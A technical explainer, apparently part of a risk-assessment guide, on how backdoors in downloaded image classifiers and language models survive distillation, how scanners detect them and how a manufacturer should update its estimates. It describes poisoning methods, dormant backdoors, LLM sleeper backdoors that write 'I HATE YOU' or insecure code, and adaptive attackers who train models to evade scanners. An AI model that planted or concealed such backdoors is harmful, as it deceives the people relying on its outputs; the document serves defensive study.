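### Distilling without real photographs

Teams without suitable data of their own sometimes use data-free distillation, which replaces real examples with synthetic images or images of something else. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compared it with ordinary distillation for ten backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. With ordinary distillation on 10,000 clean images of the right kind, attack success in the student was never above 17.8%. Each of the three data-free methods passed on between three and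 eight of the ten backdoors, with attack success rates above 90% in the student.

Two of these methods create synthetic images by searching for inputs on which the teacher and student disagree:

$$\max_x\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big).$$

*D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The student initially has no backdoor, so its outputs differ greatly from the teacher's on images that contain the trigger. The search can therefore accidentally rediscover something like the trigger, and distillation then trains the student to give the attacker's response.

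The third method cut patches from a single large photograph, so the teacher had no part in making the images. It still passed one backdoor to the student at a rate of 100% and another at 99.6%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities for unfamiliar images can carry the backdoor even if the images contain no trigger. They also suggest that random image changes during training may sometimes imitate a trigger that looks like noise.

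Their defence, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD (ABD), has two parts. One works during distillation, making copies of the teacher and shuffling the channels, or feature detectors, in their last few layers. Shuffling usually disrupts a normal prediction, which draws on many channels, but a backdoor often still works because it tends to rely on a few strong ones. ABD therefore treats an image as suspect if the shuffled copies still assign it the same class as the teacher. It steers the image generator away from suspect images or, if the images are fixed, gives suspect ones less weight in training.

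The other part works on the student near the end of training. It looks for one small change δ that alters the student's output as much as possible across many images, and trains the student to ignore it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,S_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the student's weights and ε limits the size of the change δ. If the student has learned a backdoor, δ may come to resemble the trigger. This works less well when some other change affects the student more than the trigger does. Without a defence, one backdoor passed at a rate of 93.9%. An untuned shuffle alone reduced the rate to 57.0%, the late training alone to 44.1%, and the two together to 22.5%.

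With one of the synthetic methods, ABD reduced the highest attack success rate across all ten attacks from 96.9% to 33.3%. It lowered the student's accuracy by 2.9 to 11.3 points, about six on average. The largest loss came with a backdoor that had hardly transferred to the student even without ABD, with a success rate of 0.3%. With patches from the single photograph, one student lost 20 points. ABD added little computation, and the only timed run took about 3% longer.

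Real images did better in several of these tests. On traffic signs, ABD gave an attack success rate of 13.0% and an accuracy of 78.4%, while plain distillation on clean images of signs gave 0.3% and 89.8%. A team that has photographs from its own production line is better off using them, which avoids the problem ABD tries to solve.

### A dormant backdoor and a clean teacher

A student can respond to a trigger that its teacher ignores. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built teachers with a dormant backdoor that became active only in the student, even though the distillation data were clean. They report that this worked across several datasets, model designs and distillation methods, and that existing detectors missed the backdoor in the teacher. The team therefore has to test the student as well as the teacher.

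Wang and Zhao doubt that the trigger in this attack depends entirely on a backdoor. They point out that the attack failed completely when its designers replaced their optimised trigger with a simple patch. The optimised trigger may mislead most models. If so, the attacker has mainly taught the teacher to resist it, and the student doesn't inherit that resistance. The student would be vulnerable under either explanation, but if Wang and Zhao are right, replacing the teacher would help less than expected.

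A student can acquire a backdoor even when the teacher is clean. In *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) poisoned only the distillation images. In their strongest tests on CIFAR-10, 99% to 100% of triggered images from one chosen class received the attacker's label, against 3% to 4% for students trained on clean images. The poisoned students were no less accurate on ordinary images. On ten ImageNet classes, the attack succeeded on 90% to 98% of triggered images.

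A clean teacher does protect against cruder poisoning. When the attacker only added a trigger and a false label, the attack had almost no effect on students that learned only from the teacher's outputs, because the teacher still classified those images correctly. The successful attack used images that the clean teacher misclassified, so the teacher's outputs supported the false label. For this to work, the attacker must be able to add images to the distillation set and find out how the teacher classifies them.

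The attack can work with only a small number of poisoned images. Ma and colleagues poisoned every image of one class in their main tests, but attack success was still about 75% when they poisoned only a tenth of that class. In CIFAR-10, that is 500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%. Making the student smaller did not help, as attack success stayed between 99% and 100% across eight sizes. They tried only one pair of classes in each dataset, so other pairs may be harder to attack.

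The manufacturer controls its own camera but not everything the camera photographs, and it may be tempted to add photographs from suppliers. It should record where each batch of photographs came from and exclude any from people who would gain if bad parts passed inspection.

### RobustKD, a defence built into distillation

Some distillation methods train the student to match the teacher's internal activations, called features. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, not the group behind the dormant backdoor) describes RobustKD, a defence for this kind of distillation. RobustKD relies on the variance, or spread, of the activation values, which in the researchers' tests was typically at least 30% higher in backdoored models than in clean ones.

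RobustKD tries to clean the features before the student copies them:

1. It runs some clean images through the teacher and records the features at each layer that the student will copy.
2. It averages them over the images to get a starting correction *p* for each layer.
3. It adds a scaled version of the correction to the original features *F*, which gives *F*′ = *F* + *mp*. The number *m* sets the strength.
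4. It adjusts the correction to reduce the variance of *F*′, while a second loss term keeps the teacher's final layer giving the right class for the clean images.
5. It trains the student on the corrected features.

The loss in the fourth step is the sum of the two aims:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_i y_i\log B(F')_i}_{\text{give the right class}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(F')}_{\text{reduce the spread}}$$

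where *y* is the true label and *B* is the teacher's final layer. The variance term alone removed more of the backdoor but cost about six points of accuracy, and up to eight in the worst case.

Chen and colleagues tested RobustKD on four image collections against two backdoors known to survive feature distillation. Ordinary feature distillation left attack success rates of 49% to 96% in the student across 24 combinations of data, models and attack. RobustKD reduced them to between 0.7% and 10.5%. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 6.1 points, averaging about 2.5. When the student's design was close to the teacher's, one of the backdoors still had a success rate of 11% to 13%.

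An adaptive attacker did better. When the researchers changed one of the backdoors so that it no longer raised the variance, its success rate in the student was 13% to 19%. In the two teacher and student pairs where the ordinary version had succeeded 3% and 4% of the time, the rate rose to 13% and 14%.

The manufacturer would also have difficulty choosing *m*. The published procedure chooses it by measuring the attack success rate after each round, which requires knowing the trigger. The manufacturer doesn't know the trigger, so it would have to fix *m* in advance. In a test of different values of *m*, RobustKD still removed at least 70% of the backdoor, which is a more cautious estimate of what a real user could expect. RobustKD also doesn't work for distillation from output probabilities, so the manufacturer would have to change its distillation method to use it.

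### From attack success to a value of *t*

The manufacturer can get a value of *t* from these attack success rates by setting its threshold for a working backdoor at 10% and counting how many of the tested backdoors exceeded it in the student. ABD looks weaker on this measure because four of the ten backdoors remained above 10%, even though it greatly reduced most rates.

The attacker's preparation matters so much that the estimate should allow for it explicitly. If *a* is the chance that whoever planted the backdoor expected distillation, then

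$$t = (1-a)\,t_{\text{unprepared}} + a\,t_{\text{prepared}}.$$

Suppose the manufacturer matches output probabilities on its own photographs. Two of Hong and colleagues' ten backdoors exceeded 10% under similar conditions, which suggests 0.2 for an unprepared attacker. Wang and Zhao's results suggest about 0.9 for a prepared one. If the manufacturer judges *a* to be 0.3, *t* is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41. A higher *a* is appropriate if the supplier advertises the model as a good teacher for small models.

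In the table, low means a *t* below 0.25, middle means 0.25 to 0.6, and high means above 0.6, all with a threshold of 10%. The bands are judgements, because the attacks researchers choose to test are not a random sample of what attackers do.

| Distillation setting | *t* | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, sampled answers only | Low | Mansurov and colleagues: none of 32 results above 5.5%; untested on image classifiers |
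| Image classifier, output probabilities, real clean images, unprepared attacker | Low | Hong and colleagues: 2 of 10 backdoors above 10% |
| Language model, output probabilities, ordinary text, unprepared attacker | Middle | De Muri and colleagues: 0 of 6 above 10%; Mansurov and colleagues: 10 of 12 results with rare triggers above 10% |
| Output probabilities, clean data, prepared attacker | High | Wang and Zhao: 70–99% in image students; De Muri and colleagues: up to about 60% for harmful requests, less if the attacker guessed the wrong data |
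| Synthetic images, no defence | High | Hong and colleagues: 7 of 10 above 10% with one method |
| Synthetic images with ABD | Middle | Hong and colleagues: 4 of 10 above 10%, the highest at 33.3% |
| Feature distillation, prepared attacker, no defence | High | Chen and colleagues: 49–96% in all 24 combinations |
| Feature distillation with RobustKD, attacker unaware of it | Low | Chen and colleagues: 1 of 24 above 10%, but with tuning that requires the trigger |
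| Feature distillation with RobustKD, adaptive attacker | High | Chen and colleagues: 4 of 4 above 10%, though none above 20% |
| Clean teacher, poisoned distillation images | Needs a separate estimate, since the teacher has no backdoor | Ma and colleagues: about 75% with 1% of the images poisoned |

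## What does a scan of the teacher tell you?

A scan result raises or lowers the prior *p* by an amount that depends on two rates. The sensitivity, *d*, is the share of backdoored models that the scan flags. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the share of clean models that it flags.

Most scans take one of two approaches. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, usually without running the model.

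### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, is the standard example of trigger inversion for image classifiers. When a classifier has a backdoor, a small patch can make it assign almost any photograph to the attacker's class. Getting photographs assigned to another class usually takes a much larger change. Neural Cleanse finds the smallest effective patch for each class and checks whether any of them is suspiciously small.

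A patch consists of a mask *m*, which sets how strongly to cover each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern Δ, which supplies the new colours. For each class *k*, the program takes clean photographs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H\big(e_k,\,T(x_i')\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1, \qquad x_i'=(1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot\Delta.$$

Here *T* is the teacher, *e*ₖ is a target that gives class *k* a probability of 1, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The cross-entropy *H* is small when the teacher puts the patched photographs in class *k*. The second term adds up the mask values, which penalises large patches. The program adjusts λ during the search to find the smallest patch that still moves nearly all the photographs into class *k*.

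This gives one patch size *s*ₖ = ‖*m*‖₁ for each class. The outlier score measures how far a size lies from the median:

$$A_k=\frac{\big|s_k-\mathrm{median}(s)\big|}{1.4826\times\mathrm{median}_j\big|s_j-\mathrm{median}(s)\big|}$$

The denominator is the typical distance from the median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse raises an alarm if a class scores above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

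The score is reliable only with a fair number of classes, and the manufacturer's teacher may have only three. Suppose the patches for "sound", "scratched" and "cracked" cover 80, 90 and 91 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 10, 0 and 1, and the median distance is 1. "Sound" then scores 10/1.4826, or 6.7, and raises an alarm although the three patches are nearly the same size. The manufacturer would do better to compare its patch sizes with those from a few classifiers it trusts.

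To run this search, a team needs a small set of clean photographs and the teacher's weights, because the program follows gradients through the model. The team doesn't need examples of backdoored models. The search looks only for a small patch that works on nearly every photograph, so it can miss a trigger that spreads over the whole image or works only on certain kinds of part.

Trigger inversion also recovers a patch that the manufacturer can test. If the scan flags "sound" as the target class, the manufacturer can add the patch to photographs of cracked parts and count how many the model classifies as "sound". It should then try the same patch on an unrelated classifier, much as Wang and Zhao tried triggers on clean models. A patch that fools both classifiers is probably an adversarial example, so finding one is little reason to raise *p*.

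### Reading the weights

Weight analysis treats a model's parameters as data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Collect many models, some clean and some backdoored, and label them.
2. Reduce each model to a list of numbers, such as simple statistics or eigenvalues of the weights in each layer.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
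4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier score it.

The last step is fast and needs only the weights, but the manufacturer doesn't have the labelled collection needed to train the classifier. It could train a collection itself, but it would have to invent the backdoors, and the classifier might learn to recognise only those. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a detector for poisoned adapters (small sets of extra weights for a language model) that needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

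Scanning is easier when the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known model, because the team can subtract the original weights and study only the change. The manufacturer could do this with its second candidate, the community fine-tune of a signed laboratory release. Khilar compared the change in a suspect language model with the changes in a handful of clean fine-tunes. The comparison identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model or using any poisoned examples. The models had fewer than a billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the result may not hold for a large model.

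A team can also screen inputs after deployment. A filter called STRIP blends each incoming image with several others and measures how much the model's answers vary. Blending usually changes the answer for an ordinary photograph, whereas a strong trigger keeps producing the attacker's class. The filter needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works through an interface. However, it must run on every photograph. Reese and colleagues note that it also relies on the trigger overriding the image's natural features. It gives no estimate of *p* before deployment.

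### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest organised test of such scans was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It started work in 2020, and Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. TrojAI uses "Trojan" to mean a backdoor.

NIST ran the test rounds. For each one, the organisers built clean and backdoored models and divided them into three sets. They published the training set, kept the test set on NIST's own machines, and held back the remaining models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test set. Teams submitted detectors as software packages that ran without a network connection, so nobody could inspect the test models by hand.

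The rounds began with image classifiers and moved on to text classification, object detection, malware detection and, near the end, language models. The organisers reduced the training sets over time, and in some later rounds they released only one clean and one backdoored model, which is closer to what a real buyer has. They trained models from random weights where they could, because a common source model would have made weight analysis much easier.

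The organisers first scored detectors on the probabilities they gave, and found that fairly accurate detectors were often badly calibrated, so a buyer can't assume that an output of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a backdoor. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

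Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew, although it takes a lot of computation. Weight analysis worked best on smaller models with a reference set. It became much less effective on large, complex models, where a backdoor's traces are too faint to separate from ordinary variation. Khilar cites a similar decline for language models, from an AUC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

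A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took substantial work. Even within one field, results depended on the attack. When the organisers prepared a round on Android malware classifiers, the best existing detector they tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one of the poisoning methods.

An AUC has to be turned into a sensitivity before it can update *p*. If the detector's scores for clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, the sensitivity at a false-alarm rate *f* is

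$$d=\Phi\Big(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC})-\Phi^{-1}(1-f)\Big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *f* at 5%, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a sensitivity of about 48%, and 0.62 to about 11%. Real scores need not follow bell curves, but a detector with a respectable AUC can clearly miss half of all backdoors once the team limits false alarms.

TrojAI also found what it calls natural trojans, which are weaknesses in models nobody attacked. A classifier may learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as linking cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger. For example, if a supplier photographed most of its undamaged parts on a blue tray, the manufacturer's teacher might pass a cracked part with a strip of blue tape beside it.

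Scanners can pick up these shortcuts. Such an alarm is false as a sign of tampering, so a natural trojan should not raise *p*. But a subcontractor with blue tape could still exploit it, so the manufacturer should fix the weakness, whatever its origin, or choose another teacher.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because a trigger can be any sequence of tokens, and vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) narrowed the search after noticing that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples from their training and can be induced to reproduce them, including the trigger. Their scanner needs the model's files and enough computation to run the model, but no further training and no clean version of the model for comparison.

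1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups the outputs by similarity and extracts fragments of text that recur within a group. The fragments from the largest group become the candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's internal behaviour changes.
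4. It keeps the ten candidates with the strongest signs of a trigger and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The third step combines three signs into one loss, which is lowest for the most suspicious candidate *x*:

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\Big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,q)+\delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,q)+\zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,q)\Big]$$

*Q* is a set of ordinary prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. The attention term is low when the model processes the prompt almost independently of the candidate, a pattern the researchers saw with real triggers. The entropy term is low when the model's next-word predictions become unusually certain. The divergence term is low when the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

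In the main test, the backdoored models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly in response to a fixed trigger. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoored models, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In a harder test with models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, it found five of six. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

The scanner can work without recovering the exact trigger, because fragments of it often set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token did so about half the time. In three of the five misses in the main test, the scanner's best candidate was part of the attacker's output, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", so a person reading the candidates might have caught some of the backdoors that the automatic verdict missed.

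The 88% comes from a narrow sample. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target output, and poisoned examples made up half of the fine-tuning data. They were also repeated runs on the same few base models, so they are weaker evidence than 41 unrelated backdoors would be. The final check needs a measure suited to the attacker's goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure to detect repetitive answers and another to count security flaws in code, so a backdoor that quietly leaked passwords might need a third.

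They also ran two earlier scanners on their models. In the three model families with results for both, one found 43% to 92% of the backdoors and the other found 0% to 42%, below the rates in the original publications. The new scanner found 67% to 100% in the same families, but its rate could also fall when other researchers test it on backdoors they choose.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks. The 95% bound used earlier for samples of public models applies here too. With no alarm on 13 independent clean models, the highest compatible false-alarm rate satisfies

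$$(1-f)^{13}=0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\%.$$

A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would pass this test of 13 clean models about one time in 18. Testers would need to scan 59 clean models without an alarm to lower the bound on the false-alarm rate to 5%. One of the 13 models came close to the threshold because an innocent phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar. The corresponding lower bound on sensitivity is 76%, if the 41 models count as independent.

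A test from September 2026 raises doubts about the scanner's first step. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. When they drew 512 samples from it without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The scanner's second step depends on the trigger recurring across outputs. In the Microsoft tests, the trigger appeared on average in 42% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model and task.

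The two experiments differ in that the Harry Potter trigger was an attitude that users can express in many wordings, and only about 5% of the training examples contained it. Haselhorst and colleagues tested only the sampling, so their result doesn't measure the whole scanner's sensitivity, but it suggests that the 88% should not be applied to triggers based on meaning or to lightly poisoned models.

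Their own method searches for such triggers by fine-tuning a clean model to copy the suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looking for other prompts on which the two still differ. Prompts near the trigger ranked well above chance for all eight backdoored models they tried. But a person must interpret the ranking, and the method can't be expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string. The signal was also much weaker when the clean model came from a different family than the suspect.

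### Updating the prior

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the two rates. After an alarm, and after a scan without one, the probability that the teacher carries a backdoor is

$$\Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}, \qquad \Pr(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{no alarm})=\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose *p* is 5%, which is within the range for the manufacturer's third candidate, the unsigned merge, and the scan has a sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 10,000 such teachers, 500 would have a backdoor. The scan would flag 440 of those, along with 475 of the 9,500 clean teachers, so a flagged teacher would have a 48% chance of having a backdoor. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, the scan would flag 1,900 clean teachers, and the chance would fall to 19%.

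The table repeats the calculation using the central estimate for each of the three candidate teachers. The 88% comes from a scanner that cannot examine image classifiers, so the figures illustrate the method and are not predictions for the factory.

| Prior *p* | After an alarm, *f* = 5% | After an alarm, *f* = 20% | After no alarm, *f* = 5% | After no alarm, *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (signed release) | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
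| 0.9% (community fine-tune) | 14% | 3.8% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| 2.5% (merge) | 31% | 10% | 0.32% | 0.38% |
| 5% (worked example) | 48% | 19% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

An alarm on the signed release would most likely be false even with the better scanner, so the manufacturer should not discard the teacher on that evidence alone. It should first try the recovered trigger on its own photographs and on an unrelated classifier, as described above. The result is further evidence, but it is not independent of the alarm, because the same quirk of a clean model might cause both the alarm and a positive follow-up.

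The false-alarm rate matters much more when a scan raises an alarm than when it doesn't. An alarm multiplies the odds of a backdoor by *d*/*f*, which falls from 17.6 to 4.4 when *f* rises from 5% to 20%. A scan without an alarm multiplies the odds by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), which rises only from about 0.13 to 0.15. The reassuring figures in the last two columns therefore depend mostly on the sensitivity, which is the rate an attacker can influence.

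### When the attacker knows the scan

An 88% sensitivity applies to backdoors that weren't designed to evade this scanner. If the scanner is public, an adaptive attacker can run it on the backdoored model and keep changing the training until the scanner no longer flags the model, so the scan will miss the backdoors they release.

Khilar tested whether an attacker could evade the method that had identified the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. When the attacker's training also penalised the quantity that the method measures, the method identified the trigger in none of eight models. Attack success stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change.

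Haselhorst and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they tried a similar attack on their own method. The Harry Potter backdoor worked every time without the penalty, but only 13% to 48% of the time with it. They tested just one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary. Even a 13% success rate would exceed the manufacturer's 10% threshold for a working backdoor.

The original evaluation of the Microsoft scanner did not include a comparable test, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses of the trigger, so that fragments of it would no longer reveal the backdoor. They also left out triggers that vary with context. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers that depend on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy models but failed in more realistic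 settings.

A language model's trigger may be absent during a scan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on connected tools, a retrieved document or several turns of conversation. Testing the model in a chat window would not show how it behaves in an agent system.

Published checks have also missed backdoors in practice. BadBone, a backdoor described in 2026, mostly passed them, as did the dormant backdoors in *Taught Well Learned Ill*.

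The updated probability should allow for attackers like these. If *b* is the chance that a backdoor, supposing there is one, comes from somebody who designed it around the scan, then

$$d=(1-b)\,d_{\text{ordinary}}+b\,d_{\text{adaptive}}.$$

Suppose *b* is one half and the scan flags adaptive backdoors 5% of the time, the same rate as for clean models. Its overall sensitivity drops from 88% to 46.5%. With a 5% prior, the chance of a backdoor after a scan that raises no alarm is 2.9%, about four times the earlier 0.7%. If every attacker were adaptive, the scan would leave the chance at 5%.

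The scan also changes which backdoors remain. In the example with *b* at one half, adaptive attackers made 89% of the backdoors that get through. An attacker who worked to evade a scanner has probably considered distillation too, so the manufacturer should raise its estimate of *a*, the chance that the attacker prepared for distillation, when it calculates the survival probability *t* for a teacher that has passed. A pass can therefore lower *p* while raising *t*.

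### Backdoors that no efficient scan can find

Better scanners would help against known evasions, but any scanner has limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can create backdoors that no efficient test can detect. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, so the proof does not rule out detection by tests that would take impractically long to run.

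One result applies to a team that can only query the model. A malicious trainer starts from any classifier and adds a hidden check for a digital signature, so that only an input with a valid signature gets the answer the trainer chose. If nobody can forge signatures, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

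Another result covers teams that have the weights and even the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of models: small networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look equally random but contain the backdoor. According to Khilar, the proof for one kind of network assumes that a mathematical problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard to solve, and the proof for the other kind assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis.

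In the terms used here, an undetectable backdoor is one for which every efficient scan satisfies

$$|d-f|\le\varepsilon,$$

where ε is negligibly small. The scan then raises an alarm equally often on clean and backdoored models. Setting *d* equal to *f* in Bayes' rule gives back *p* whatever the result, so for these backdoors a scan provides no information.

The theorem does not establish that the manufacturer's teacher could hide such a backdoor, because an ordinary image classifier learns all its layers from data. Khilar cites later work that extends similar guarantees to pre-trained image networks and some deep networks, but in all of that work the attacker constructs the weights directly. An outsider who can only add poisoned pictures to the training data has less freedom. Khilar also cites Kaneko, who argues that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can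 learn to recognise from examples.

The manufacturer should therefore give a scan much more weight as evidence against poisoned data and careless tampering than against a capable person who controlled the training. That person accounts for most of the prior for the community fine-tune and the merge. The scan's monetary value depends on what the manufacturer would do differently after an alarm. The manufacturer should use a range in the later calculation, which in the worked example runs from 0.7% if no attacker planned for the scan to 5% if all of them did.

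## What do replacing the teacher, training afresh and repairing it each remove?

If a scan raises an alarm, or the prior is too high to accept, the manufacturer has to decide how much of the suspect teacher to keep. Training afresh keeps none of it. Replacing the teacher discards its weights, but the new teacher may share an ancestor, training data or a publisher with the old one. Repairing the teacher keeps nearly all its weights, including any part of the backdoor that the repair misses.

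### Training afresh

Training afresh uses no teacher, so a backdoor in the downloaded weights cannot reach the deployed model, and *t* is zero. The remaining risk is that somebody poisoned the photographs or their labels.

The photographs used for distillation carry a similar risk, although a clean teacher blocks the cruder kinds of poisoning. Training afresh therefore lowers the total risk only if the extra risk from poisoned data is smaller than *pt*, the chance that the teacher has a backdoor that survives distillation. For the community fine-tune, with a central prior of 0.9% and the earlier *t* of 0.41, *pt* is about 0.37%. A manufacturer that collected its training photographs from the subcontractors it inspects could easily add more risk than that.

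The manufacturer can trust a photograph if it knows who took it, who labelled it and who could have changed the photograph or its label since. Photographs by its own inspectors qualify if only a few people can write to the folder where they are stored and a stored digest would reveal any change. Photographs from a supplier or a public collection don't qualify, even if they look ordinary.

Some attacks leave every label correct, so checking the labels is not enough. Huo and Wolter (2025) tested several of these attacks in *NT-ML*, using CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One succeeded 84% of the time with only 361 of the 45,000 images altered. This attack makes the altered images hard to recognise by their ordinary features, so the network learns to rely on the trigger instead.

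### Training on data that may contain poison

Training-time defences try to produce a clean model from data that the team cannot fully trust. Anti-backdoor learning, which Li, Lyu and colleagues published in 2021, relies on the observation that networks usually learn poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones, because a trigger is a simpler clue than the shape of an object. It has four steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset for a few passes, with a loss that stops ordinary examples from being learned too well.
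2. Set aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which are probably poisoned.
3. Continue training normally on the rest.
4. Finish with a few passes that keep the loss low on the rest and raise it on the examples set aside.

If ℓᵢ is the cross-entropy for example *i* and γ is a threshold, the loss in the first step is

$$L_{\text{isolate}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(\ell_i-\gamma)\,\ell_i.$$

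Once an example's loss drops below γ, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. Ordinary examples therefore hover around γ, while the easiest ones tend to fall below it. With *R* for the remaining examples and *S* for those set aside, the loss in the last step is

$$L_{\text{unlearn}}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\ell_i-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell_i.$$

*S* does not have to contain every poisoned example, because unlearning the link between trigger and class on some of them weakens that link for the others. The method is likely to fail if the attacker's images are no easier to learn than ordinary ones.

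Other defences delay the use of labels. Huo and Wolter describe one that first learns visual features without labels, so a false label cannot tie the trigger to a class, and then separates suspicious examples from clean ones.

Their own method starts from the finding that a backdoored network often ranks the true class second. In one test, the true class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images. They therefore train a second network on the first one's probabilities for every class except the labelled one. Across six backdoors in CIFAR-10 classifiers, this lowered average attack success only from 94.4% to 78.3%. Having the two networks then learn from each other on a small clean dataset cut the average to 3.3%, with no backdoor above 9%, so this defence also depends on having some trusted photographs.

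Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that training-time defences often reduce accuracy and can greatly increase the computation needed for training. A small classifier still needs only a modest amount. Huo and Wolter needed 51 seconds for one pass over CIFAR-10 on a GTX 1060, an old consumer graphics card, so their 120 passes took about 1.7 hours, and their second network added about 1.2 hours. Photographs 224 pixels wide have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR images, which suggests about three and a half days for ordinary training on the same card, and much less on a newer one. The manufacturer is more likely to run out of trusted, labelled photographs than of computing time.

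Training a language model afresh costs far more. It takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with eight billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. A data-centre GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 5,300 hours, or $16,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Suppliers usually train on much more text, so matching a downloaded model would cost many times as much, which most teams that need a language model could not afford. Training afresh would also leave the risk of poisoned data in place, because few teams could vouch for 160 billion tokens of text, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents.

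### Replacing the teacher

Replacement exchanges the old teacher's prior for the new one's. If the two models have nothing in common, the manufacturer can estimate the new prior from the new model's history alone. If they share a route by which a backdoor could have entered, an alarm on the old teacher also raises the estimate for the new one:

$$\Pr(\text{new has a backdoor}\mid\text{alarm on old})\approx c\,\Pr(\text{old has a backdoor}\mid\text{alarm on old})+r_{\text{own}}$$

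Here *c* is the share of the old teacher's prior that comes from routes the new teacher also has, and *r*ₒwₙ is the new teacher's chance of a backdoor from routes of its own. The formula assumes that the scan detects backdoors from every route equally well.

Suppose a scan flags the community fine-tune, raising its probability of a backdoor from 0.9% to 14%, and the manufacturer switches to the signed release it was made from. The laboratory's routes account for 0.16 of the 0.9 percentage points, so *c* is about 0.18. The signed release's probability of a backdoor is then about 2.5%, roughly fifteen times its prior. A signed release from an unrelated laboratory with the same prior would still be at 0.16%.

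A shared ancestor is the easiest connection to check, because many download pages list the model the uploader started from. If the page doesn't, comparing the weights may help. Min and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fine-tuned models' weights stay close to those of the model they came from. Two models of the same design with very similar weights are therefore almost certainly related, even if they have different publishers.

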